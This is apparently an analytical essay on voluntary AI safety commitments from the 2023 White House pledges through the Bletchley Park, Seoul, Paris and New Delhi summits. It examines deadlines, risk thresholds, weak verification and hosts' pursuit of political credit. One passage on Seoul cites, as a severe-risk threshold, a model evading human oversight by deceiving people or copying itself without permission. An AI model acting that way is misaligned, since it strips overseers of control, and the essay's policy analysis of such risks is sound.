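Zients argued for speed more often than anyone. In June he told Diamond that with AI "you've got to measure time in weeks", because the technology would overtake any government that took years to act. In July he said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that the government had learned from its failure to regulate social media early, and that "we've got to move fast" and "we cannot chase this technology".

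*Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (Castro and Omaar, 2023) argued that governments can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws. The White House took 11 weeks to obtain the first set and less than eight more to obtain the second. Zients had already told Bloomberg in July that officials had to "figure out the next round of commitments" as the technology changed.

Speed does not explain why nobody arranged to check the results. Axios found no clear benchmarks for judging whether the companies had kept their promises. The White House could not say when the companies would report on their own progress or when outsiders would check it. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

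Zients said the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* reported that there was no exact plan for doing so. The July text did not include the "appropriate methods" an official had promised in June. Adding a sentence that asked each company to publish a progress report after six months would hardly have delayed the announcement. The companies might have refused, but no public account of the drafting shows that the White House asked them.

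*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, found that the government never created a way to monitor the promises or tell the public about them. The paper had to score companies on what they chose to publish, and the average score was 54%.

### The warning and the reply

Critics worried that the pledges would make it easier to put off a law. Axios reported that they fell far short of several bills that members of Congress had recently drafted, and could become "a rationale to slow-walk harder-edged legislation". Ee and O'Brien left open whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation. The DeepLearning.AI article said that voluntary guidelines could ease the pressure for top-down control if companies followed them in good faith, so even pledges that companies kept could delay a law.

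Officials replied that the pledges were no substitute for legislation, and one told reporters that the White House was in touch with Congress. Zients wanted legislation to pay for experts, give regulators authority over companies and "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, promised "waves of action".

The second set of pledges came the day before senators were due to meet AI executives privately to discuss possible laws, as Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) reported. The timing fits both a critic's view that the pledges were meant to make legislation look less urgent and a supporter's view that they were meant to build momentum for it.

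Better evidence came on 30 October 2023, 101 days after the first pledge, when Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order is a presidential directive that has legal force without a vote in Congress. This one required the companies with the most powerful systems to share safety test results and other information with the government, according to Fortune (2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence.

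This turned part of the second commitment, on information sharing, into a legal duty. The administration also prepared rules requiring companies to tell the government when they began building powerful models, according to GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI*. Most of the pledge stayed voluntary, including watermarks, prizes for finding flaws and research on social risks.

The executive order took longer than the pledge, and Biden seems to have accepted that. Landers and Barr (2023) reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* that Biden told advisers to take the time they needed because the policy was so important. But in the same article, Zients said Biden had told his team to move fast.

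The order, unlike the pledge, gave officials deadlines. The White House reported that by July 2024 federal agencies had completed every task due within 270 days. They had hired more than 200 AI specialists, and the government's new AI Safety Institute had drafted guidelines to help developers prevent misuse of their models.

The order was vulnerable because another president could cancel it. Turner Lee and Malamud (January 2024) warned in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* that Biden's AI policies might be temporary without support from Congress. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

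Wang and colleagues noted that nobody withdrew the pledges when the executive order was revoked. The order had contained the only compulsory measures. The companies had said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The revocation left the United States further from such regulations than it had been a year earlier, so the pledges still stood by their own terms, at least on paper.

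### Credit or bridge

The first seven signatories fit the bridge explanation well. Fist judged that they included most of the companies able to build the most advanced systems. Inflection, the youngest and smallest of the seven, signed, but Apple did not. Seamans, writing for New York University's business school, listed Apple among the notable absentees. If the White House had mainly wanted famous names, it would have tried hard to get Apple, although it may have tried and Apple may have refused.

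The September group is harder to explain. Eight more companies signed, more than doubling the number of signatories, as a host seeking credit would want. But some of them did little to develop models of their own, and Wang and colleagues thought the promise to protect model weights suited such companies badly. The White House returned to the same subject and widened the scope, as the bridge explanation predicts, but it also loosened the terms, which that explanation does not predict.

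The executive order is the strongest evidence that the pledge was a bridge to binding rules, because it imposed a binding duty on the same subject within four months of the voluntary pledge. Biden would probably have signed something similar without the pledge, since officials were already telling CNN in June about the executive orders they were preparing. The pledge could still have been a bridge, because officials were working on binding rules while it was in effect. They also repeatedly asked for a statute, which Congress did not pass.

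The lack of checks, however, is what we would expect if the White House sought the pledges for political credit. In July 2024 it published a fact sheet detailing what its own agencies had done in 270 days, and announced there that Apple had made the same pledges as the other companies. It published no comparable account of what the companies had done.

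## How summit dates shaped the promises made at Bletchley Park and Seoul

On 7 June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety before anyone had agreed what would come out of it. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised that countries, companies and researchers would meet "this autumn" to "agree safety measures". Sunak had therefore set himself a public deadline, which the Biden White House did not have when it began talking to AI companies in May 2023.

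A host that has announced a summit can't easily come away without an agreement. If it can't get what it wanted by the date, it can either cancel or settle for what the others will accept. Cancelling after inviting world leaders would be a public failure, so the host will usually settle, and the companies know this.

### What a deadline does to bargaining

The deadline effect is economists' term for the tendency to reach agreement just before time runs out. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker studied it in laboratory experiments in 1988. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) reports that agreements in that work bunched near the end of the allotted time, and that changes in the bargaining conditions affected this pattern far less than other features of the outcome. It also cites a sample of civil court cases in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13%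 on the day of the trial.

One reason is that a negotiator can gain by waiting. Gneezy and colleagues had 96 people, most of them students in Boston, play a game in pairs to divide 25 tokens worth five cents each. One player made a series of rising offers, and the other could accept or hold out for more. If the first player stopped making offers, both got nothing. Without a deadline, the accepted offers averaged 13.34 tokens, slightly more than half. A three-minute deadline lowered the average to 11.48, and a one-minute deadline to 10.52. The deadline helped the player making the offers, who could wait until the last seconds and leave the other player no time to hold out for more.

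A deadline does not guarantee agreement. By a calculation from the same data, pairs reached agreement in 87% of games without a deadline, 80% with three minutes and 78% with one minute. But *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pooled the results of many studies, found that high time pressure made agreement more likely and led negotiators to concede more. Time pressure affected how people negotiated more when the issues were simple, and less when the other side was inflexible. AI safety is not simple, so this research gives only modest support to the idea that a summit date forces companies to concede.

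There is better evidence that haste affects what people agree to. *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law* (Galbraith, 2015) reviews experiments in which negotiators under time pressure tended to divide up what was already on offer instead of looking for a deal that would leave both sides better off. In one experiment, two groups had the same amount of time, but the experimenter told one group that it was plenty and the other that it would be tight. The second group found fewer inventive deals, so feeling rushed seems to do harm by itself.

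Peace talks show a similar pattern. *Time to agree* (Pinfari, 2010) compared 68 episodes of negotiation over territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. Talks under high time pressure produced both broad and limited agreements, but lasting agreements were consistently associated with little or no time pressure.

Galbraith thought that many of the laboratory findings have "at least modest relevance" to international affairs, but that considerable uncertainty remains. Their relevance to an AI summit is also uncertain, because students dividing $1.25 with a stranger risk very little and may not meet that person again, while governments and AI companies expect to deal with each other for years.

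Two other differences matter more. In the experiment, both players lose everything when time runs out, whereas a company that refuses to sign at a summit can carry on with its business, and the host has more to lose than the company does. If anything, this puts the host in a weaker position than the players in the laboratory, although no public account shows a company deliberately holding out until the last week before Bletchley Park or Seoul.

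The other difference is that the players had a fixed sum to divide, so they either agreed or failed, whereas people drafting a summit text can keep weakening it until everybody accepts. We should therefore expect a summit date to produce vague agreements more often than no agreement, and look for the deadline effect by reading the texts closely.

### Twenty-one weeks to Bletchley Park

Sunak announced the summit exactly 21 weeks before it opened on 1 November. He had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and in June he told London Tech Week that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. Officials had still not settled this while preparing for the summit, according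 to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*.

According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began formal talks with countries and AI developers in early September. That left them about eight weeks before the Bletchley Park summit.

British officials spent much of the time before the Bletchley Park summit on the declaration by governments. Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* reported that Sunak's advisers had travelled to China, the EU and the United States to work on the text. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft dated 16 October, which officials hoped to finish by 25 October, a week before the summit.

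The draft's best-known sentence was already close to its final wording. It warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". In the version Axios quoted after the summit, "significant" had become "serious".

The companies had a separate task. In September the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas that she asked them to cover. Six roughly match promises in the White House pledge of that July, such as testing for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. The other three were new:

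- monitoring how people misuse a model after its release
- checking training data for material that could make a model more dangerous
- "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what to do as models become more powerful

Responsible capability scaling became important at Seoul. Under this approach, a company says ahead of time which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and how dangerous a model's abilities would have to be before the company slowed or paused its work.

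The companies met the deadline. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies on 27 October, five days before the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's web page also links to a seventh policy, from Inflection.

On the same day, the government published its own paper on good safety practice, describing what a company's safety policy might contain. In a note for journalists, officials said the practices did not represent "government policy that must be enacted", so companies didn't have to adopt them.

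Donelan's request still produced a real result. The White House pledge set no date for companies to report on their progress, whereas Donelan asked for documents by a known date and got them within two months. Outsiders could then read what each company claimed to do and compare it with the others. Companies could meet the request in the time available because they could answer it by describing what they already did.

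### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

The main outcome involving companies at the Bletchley Park summit was the 2 November statement on safety testing. Because it was a chair's statement, the companies did not have to sign anything, which helps a host short of time.

The testing statement has a narrower list of participants than the declaration from the day before. China endorsed the declaration but does not appear in the testing statement. The table shows what the statement contains for each party and how the government's closing press notice presented it.

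| Party | Chair's statement | Press notice |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Recognised the importance of working with governments on tests; have a responsibility to devise and conduct tests | Agreed a "ground-breaking plan" with governments |
| Governments | Recognised a growing role in seeing that outsiders test models; plan to invest in testing and to share results | Agreed that they have a role, so that companies are no longer solely responsible |
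| Britain | Has launched an AI Safety Institute, which will build its testing process in time for the next generation of models | Launched a "global hub" that leading companies and nations back |

In the statement, no company promises to hand over a model before release, wait for test results or change anything if the results are bad. The companies join in some general language about collaboration, but nearly all the plans are for governments, which hedge by saying they "will plan to" collaborate and will develop shared standards "in due course". Only Britain had a task with an approximate date, which was to have its institute ready for models due out in 2024.

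Sunak called this "a historic agreement, with governments and AI companies working together" to test models before and after release. In the body of the press notice, officials also wrote that countries and companies had agreed a plan. They used the more accurate "recognised" only once, for the two sides' roles in testing. Anyone who read only the notice would have got a stronger impression of agreement than the statement supports.

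The participants' comments in the notice are more cautious. The UK government quoted only two company leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both welcomed the new institute but did not promise to give it a model. The German government was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

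News reports differed on how much the companies had agreed to. Axios ran the headline that global leaders "commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing" and reported that the companies had "signed on" to a non-binding agreement. Rappler carried a more exact report that governments and companies had agreed "on the principle" that developers and others should rigorously assess models before and after release. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers called the outcome "a joint agreement" on testing.

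In June the British government had said the summit would agree on safety measures. In November the participants agreed that such measures were important and that governments would plan them. This is what we would expect if officials had kept weakening the text until everyone could accept it in time for the summit. No earlier draft of the testing statement is public, though, so we can't tell what Britain first asked for.

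Another, more innocent explanation is that nobody in late 2023 knew how to test a frontier model properly. The participants called evaluation "a complex technical challenge", and the government acknowledged in its notice of 27 October that the field had no established best practice. A statement with precise tests might have been wrong. But ignorance about testing methods does not explain why no company promised access, which officials had been discussing since June. A company can agree to let a government institute examine a model for a month before anyone has settled how the institute should do it.

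### The three outcomes at Seoul

At Seoul, six months later, the companies did sign a text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It has three "outcomes" and eight numbered paragraphs, and is much more specific than anything from Bletchley Park.

Five of the eight paragraphs come under Outcome 1, which is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back any model they cannot keep below them. They also promise to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, to monitor how close a model comes to the thresholds, to explain what they will do if a model reaches one, and to keep investing in their ability to do these things.

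Outcome 2 is that companies are accountable. In its single paragraph, they promise to make particular people responsible for the work and give them enough resources to do it. The companies are accountable mainly to themselves, since the text gives no outside body the power to check on them.

Outcome 3 is that outsiders can see what the companies are doing. Each company promises to publish information about how it is carrying out the commitments, unless it judges that this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It also promises to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing its models, so a company that involves none of them could apparently keep this promise by saying so.

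The companies were to publish all of this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The idea closely resembles responsible capability scaling, which Donelan had asked companies to describe the previous autumn. It was one of nine suggested topics before Bletchley Park, and it became the centre of the Seoul pledge, which covered more companies and set a deadline.

Most importantly, the pledge left companies to set their own thresholds. Under the text AGORA archived, a company may define them by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use the model. One company might stop at a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and another at some estimated probability of mass casualties. Both would have kept the promise, but an outsider would struggle to say which was stricter. Tech Monitor pointed out that the signatories had not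 agreed on a common and precise definition.

The text requires that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This is useful because a company that promises only to avoid unacceptable harm has not met the requirement. But nobody at Seoul had the job of deciding whether a company's framework met it.

Sunak said at Bletchley Park that governments should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". But at Seoul, companies agreed to assess their models against risk thresholds that they would set themselves, after taking advice.

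On the second day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

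These thresholds were not due at Seoul either. Governments aimed to have proposals ready to discuss before the French summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* carried the subheading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France". The companies' frameworks were due at the French summit too. This timing was awkward because the companies had promised to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements, but they would have to write them while governments were still working out what to propose.

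### Sixteen companies from several continents

In its opening-day headline, the British government emphasized where the companies came from, announcing a "historic first" by companies "spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East". Sunak said the world first was having "so many leading AI companies from so many different parts of the globe" accept the same commitments. A reader with no technical knowledge can understand this immediately, unlike a threshold for intolerable risk.

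The claim was true, but it depended on a few companies. Ten of the 16 companies were North American and one, Mistral AI, was European. Nine of these 11 had already signed the White House pledge, and the other two, Mistral AI and xAI, had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley Park. The headline could include "Asia" and "Middle East" only because of the remaining five, which were new to these pledges: Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

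The Chinese company Zhipu.ai was especially valuable to the hosts because its place on the list let Britain and South Korea announce an agreement that included companies from both of "the world's two biggest AI powers", as the press notice called the United States and China. Chinese officials attended the Seoul summit, but China is not among the signatories of the governments' own ministerial statement.

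Even a host who cared only about safety would have wanted a Chinese developer to sign. A developer may be reluctant to hold back a dangerous model if it expects a foreign rival to release one anyway, so a pledge that covers only American companies is less useful than one that also covers their competitors.

Precise wording is harder to agree on when 16 companies under several legal systems have to accept every sentence. This may partly explain why the Seoul text repeats "as appropriate", though the White House text of July 2023 was also loosely worded and had only seven signatories, all of them American.

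The British technology department also used the headline to respond to questions about legislation. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Computer Weekly asked the department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough after reports that some companies had not yet given the government the access it expected. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were "a historic first", which describes the list fairly but answers neither question.

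Officials kept adding to the list after the summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened, the British government added Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to 20 and raised the number of Chinese companies from one to three.

The original signatories had almost nine months to write a safety framework before the Paris deadline, while the four newcomers had a weekend. Either the newcomers had already prepared their frameworks or they were signing up to a deadline they would probably miss. The government's list does not distinguish them from the companies that had signed the previous May.

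The late additions do not fit the credit explanation especially well. Sunak was no longer prime minister, and MLex learned of the new names from an update to a government document, which was unlikely to attract much attention. Officials may simply have thought more companies should be bound by the same promises.

### Leaving the details to the next summit

At both Bletchley Park and Seoul, the hosts met the summit deadline by announcing the part of each promise that everyone could accept and leaving the difficult part for the next meeting. The table tracks the main promises.

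| Promise | Detail left open | When it was due |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023: early access to models for Britain | How much access, and to what | Still under negotiation before Bletchley Park |
| November 2023: governments and companies to work together on testing | Shared methods and standards | "In due course"; ministers returned to testing guidelines at Seoul |
| May 2024: companies to publish safety frameworks | Each company's thresholds | French summit, February 2025 |
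| May 2024: governments to develop shared thresholds | The thresholds themselves | Proposals before the French summit |

The British had planned a series of summits from the beginning. Milligan and Deutsch reported in October 2023 that Britain wanted follow-up meetings every six months. The UK government (2023) confirmed the next hosts on the first day at Bletchley Park, before the testing session. Negotiators who know there will be another meeting can leave a hard question open without admitting that they failed to answer it.

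Donelan called the Seoul agreements the beginning of "Phase Two", in which the world would take "concrete steps". This made the summit part of a larger plan in which the thresholds could reasonably come later. It also let Britain and South Korea announce the frameworks as an achievement in May 2024, nine months before anyone could read the full set.

This arrangement suits politicians who want credit. The host announces the pledges, while the awkward task of checking whether companies kept them falls to the host of a later summit. That host has little reason to spend its opening day on a predecessor's pledges. If the results are disappointing, it can blame the companies or the previous host, or focus on other topics.

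None of this shows that British or Korean officials left the thresholds open to avoid work. Writing a threshold for biological weapons is hard, and a bad one agreed in two days could do more harm than having none. But the arrangement affects who gets the credit in the same way, whatever the officials intended.

### What a regular timetable can add

The best case for summits is that, without them, nobody would have had a deadline. Galbraith described an experiment in which proofreaders each had to correct errors in three texts. Some had to return one text a week for three weeks, some had a single deadline at the end, and others chose their own dates. Those with weekly deadlines caught the most errors, and those with a single deadline caught the fewest. A series of summits could work like the weekly deadlines, by making companies and governments show something at regular intervals instead of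 promising to finish eventually.

The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Galbraith's main example, supports arguments both for and against deadlines. Governments discussed a ban from the late 1960s with little emphasis on deadlines, and she thought the lack of hurry may have helped them write an unusually creative treaty. But they finished only after President George H. W. Bush called in May 1991 for a target date, and the text went to the UN General Assembly in September 1992. The slow start and the late deadline seem to have worked well together. The AI summits also had firm dates, but they didn't follow 20 years of preparation.

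Deadlines also helped after the treaty was in place. In 2013, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons and accepted deadlines for removing and destroying them. It missed some and appears to have kept using chlorine as a weapon. Even so, journalists and other governments could measure its progress against the deadlines, and press coverage was heaviest around them. By August 2014, 94% of Syria's declared stockpile was gone.

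The AI record shows some signs of the same pressure. The companies' safety policies came out five days before the Bletchley Park summit. Governments at that summit commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared shortly before the Seoul summit, and a further edition was due in time for the summit in France. The policies and the report were produced because a summit was coming, but both were more than press notices.

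People who have been meaning to sign something often do it as a set date approaches. Of the 11 countries that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention after its first year, four did so in the final month before signing closed. The four companies that joined the Seoul list just before the French summit may be another example.

Companies may also copy each other's pledges. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the wording strongly similar to Seoul's, including promises to test models for severe threats. The Chinese sponsors presented the commitments as a domestic initiative, and the similarity does not prove that Seoul was the cause, since the White House pledge had also included testing. Whatever the cause, DeepSeek had not signed at Seoul but had now made similar commitments.

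The comparison with chemical weapons is limited because the convention has a permanent organisation that keeps monitoring countries' compliance when their governments change, while the AI summits relied on the next host to follow up. A Seoul signatory that published nothing would face questions in France only if the French government, journalists or rival companies chose to ask them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that the talk in Paris was more about the benefits of AI than its risks.

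## What Paris and New Delhi asked of companies instead

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul were due at the French summit in February 2025. By then, France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and was asking companies mainly for investment. A year later, India asked companies for data on how people use AI and for tests of their models in more languages. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed at both Seoul and New Delhi, so the change came more from the hosts' choices than from which companies signed.

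### What France announced

President Emmanuel Macron announced the biggest result, €109 billion of investment in French AI, before the summit opened. Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025) shows him giving a national television interview around the same time. In his speech on the first evening, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he mentioned the sum at least three times. He thanked the investors but also said the summit had helped to confirm the investment.

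Macron compared the total with Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project that OpenAI had launched the month before, and said it was "the same ratio" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He was about right relative to population, since the United States has roughly five times as many people as France and the American figure was about four and a half times as large.

The largest part of the €109 billion was a planned investment of €30 billion to €50 billion by the United Arab Emirates, so the total could vary by €20 billion on that alone. Some of the money was not new. Reuters listed a €6 billion plan by Amazon, which had already pledged €1.2 billion of it at a French investment event in May 2024.

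Officials later made the figures look firmer. *L'intelligence artificielle*, a May 2025 summary by the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, lists the Emirati money as a flat €50 billion. Under the heading of €109 billion for France, it also lists €200 billion of investment across Europe, which cannot be part of the smaller sum.

The table shows the main results.

| Result | Size | Who made the promise |
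|---|---|---|
| Investment in France | €109 billion over several years | French and foreign investors |
| Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest | $400 million to start | Governments, charities and companies |
| Coalition for environmentally sustainable AI | 91 partners at launch, nearly 140 by May | Companies, governments and others |
| Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 60 endorsers at first, 64 by May | Governments and two regional bodies |

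Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names Google and Salesforce among the foundation's funders. The foundation's purposes include paying for AI safety tools, so the French list still included safety. But companies joined these projects as investors, donors or partners, and none of the four results required them to test a model for severe risks.

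China signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, a summary by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on international institutions, inclusivity and the environment.

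### The safety frameworks in Paris

Before the summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* warned that the credibility of the whole summit series depended on companies and governments keeping their earlier promises. It called for progress reports on the safety frameworks in particular.

The French government had promised an opportunity to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by major AI companies. The promise took up a single sentence of the French Presidency's 25-page *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

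Officials did not take stock of the companies' pledges on the main stage. CSIS found that many companies had met the deadline, but none presented its framework at the summit. They talked about innovation and showed new products instead. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the organisers had left out any follow-up with the companies that owed frameworks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, reported in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants had hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city.

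The official documents largely support these writers, who were predictably disappointed because they wanted Paris to continue the work of Bletchley Park. In the statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, the signatories "commend" the role of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. The commentary on eTrade for all called this wording just short of ignoring the commitments. The statement also contains none of the shared risk thresholds that governments at Seoul had hoped to discuss in France. In its May summary, the foreign ministry counted about 60 deliverables but did not mention the frameworks.

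France did do some safety work of its own, launching a national institute in January 2025 to evaluate AI models and study risks to national security. The institute's work is slow and technical, so France probably didn't create it only to win praise. But officials also advertised it in Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a brochure for investors, as the first European institute of its kind, although Britain had opened one in 2023.

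### The two New Delhi commitments

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in February 2026. Companies there accepted the two-part New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

The first is "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage". Companies agreed to study how people use their systems and to publish the results as anonymous statistics. For example, a company might report what share of its users ask for help with programming. Governments could then see which jobs AI is changing and which skills workers may need.

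The second commitment, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is for companies and governments to develop data sets, benchmarks (standard tests) and expertise for neglected languages and cultures. Developers have tested their models most thoroughly in English, and a model that gives sound medical advice in English may give worse advice in a language with less training data. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that companies keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods, and mentioned no deadline or minimum number of languages.

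A company could therefore keep the second promise by testing its model in a few more languages, even if the tests show that it works badly in them. The companies promised only the tests, though better tests may well lead to better models because developers tend to improve what they measure.

The signatories included five large American companies and four Indian ones: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. None of the four had signed at Seoul. Free Press Journal quoted the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, distinguishing "leading frontier AI companies" from "our own AI companies". Listing them together briefly gave the smaller Indian firms the same standing as Google, which a minister would want regardless of his views on safety.

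Vaishnaw claimed more credit for India than for himself. In DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, he said the initiative put India "at the forefront" of a view of AI governance led by the Global South. At the summit's opening, he had described wider access to AI as Prime Minister Modi's vision.

Neither commitment covers the severe risks addressed at Seoul, though the subject came up in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the international scientific report on AI risks there, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), and governments agreed in their declaration that secure and robust AI is "foundational" to trust.

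Vaishnaw expected $200 billion of investment within two years, even more than the French total. Nolan thought that India's own conglomerates probably accounted for much of it. But if Reliance spread the $110 billion in its published plan evenly over seven years, and Adani spread its $100 billion evenly over the years to 2035, they would together spend about $50 billion in the first two years, a quarter of Vaishnaw's total. Unless they plan to spend heavily at the start, most of the money must come from elsewhere.

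### Benefits that a politician can point to

Mayhew's theory of credit claiming fits investment pledges better than safety pledges. A data centre is built in a particular place, so a politician can tell the people there what they will gain. The French government had identified 35 suitable sites before the summit.

Investment also provides a steady supply of announcements, which matters if, as Grimmer and colleagues found, voters respond more to the number of credit claims than to the sums of money involved. In May 2025, three months after the summit, the Emirati fund MGX and its partners announced a joint venture to build a large AI campus near Paris, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). MGX and France's public investment bank later said they would soon choose a second site.

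Those announcements also show that work on the investment continued after the summit. The French government did no comparable public follow-up on the safety frameworks. This suggests that it cared more about the investment, though its reasons may have been economic as well as electoral.

The electoral benefit may also be smaller than the headline sums suggest. Euronext's *Major investment pledges* reported that the second site would cost about €7.5 billion and create 700 permanent jobs, or more than €10 million per job. Macron's appeal to national pride may have helped him more. He called the investment a message of pride and said France was "back in the race".

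Language has a similar advantage over safety, because a farmer can ask a chatbot a question in Marathi and judge the answer herself. Organised groups also care about language. Most of the audience barely noticed when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke about languages in Paris. But according to UN Geneva's *Mind your language* (2025), an adviser to the international organisation of French-speaking countries took his words as a sign that companies were listening after two years of quiet negotiation. The adviser belonged to the kind of small, well-informed audience that Mayhew had in mind.

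The promise about usage data does not fit well with the idea that hosts sought pledges for political credit. Anonymous statistics on what people type into chatbots are useful to labour economists and ministries, but they seem unlikely to win many votes. A host who wanted only political credit could have asked for something more popular, such as free AI tools for schools.

The desire for credit also doesn't explain why different hosts chose different subjects. Biden and Sunak wanted credit too, and they asked for safety pledges. If the same motive can lead to a safety pledge one year and a data centre the next, it explains why hosts want something to announce but does little to explain what they choose.

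### Washington, development and disagreement about risk

The most obvious alternative explanation is the change of government in the United States. Trump had been in office for three weeks when the Paris summit opened. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* reported that his vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. A host hoping for an American signature had good reason to avoid discussing safety.

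But France had changed direction before the American election. In July 2024, Pouget wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the French government had already given severe risks a lower priority. Apple signed the Biden White House's safety pledge that same week.

The final statement also suggests that Washington did not dictate it. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or end humanity's control of its own future), environmental harm and the United Nations. The published text refers to the UN several times and welcomes a body to monitor AI's energy use, but it does not mention existential risk. If the report was accurate, France kept the two subjects it cared about and dropped the one it already thought exaggerated.

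American influence may have mattered more in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, yet his government endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings pointed out that the declaration calls its frameworks voluntary and non-binding. India also joined an American-led alliance on computer chips during the summit, so it had reasons to avoid an argument with Washington. But the same administration collected its own safety pledges in September 2026, so opposing global rules need not mean opposing pledges.

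India's development needs explain much of what it asked for. Pouget observed that many countries worry most about missing the benefits of AI. India has 22 official languages and a very large young workforce, so a model that works poorly in Tamil, or a sudden loss of entry-level jobs, is an immediate problem there. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau described AI in its summit briefing as a tool for access, inclusion and equity. The two commitments follow directly from those aims, and Indian officials might have chosen them even if they had no interest in publicity.

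France and India may also have disagreed with Britain about which problems matter most. An AI commission appointed by the French government largely dismissed the severe risks as hype. It worried instead about a few companies controlling AI, disruption to jobs and the loss of languages and cultures. It suspected that safety rules would keep new competitors out of a market that American companies dominated. In Paris, Vance similarly suggested that large companies ask for safety regulation because it protects them, although the companies he wanted to help were American.

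The summit's results match the commission's concerns fairly closely. Current AI was meant to widen access to a technology that a few companies control, and it pays for work on languages. The signatories also agreed to create a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. Anne Bouverot led both the commission and the preparations for the summit. A host's sincerity is easier to believe when it has published its views first and its deliverables follow from them.

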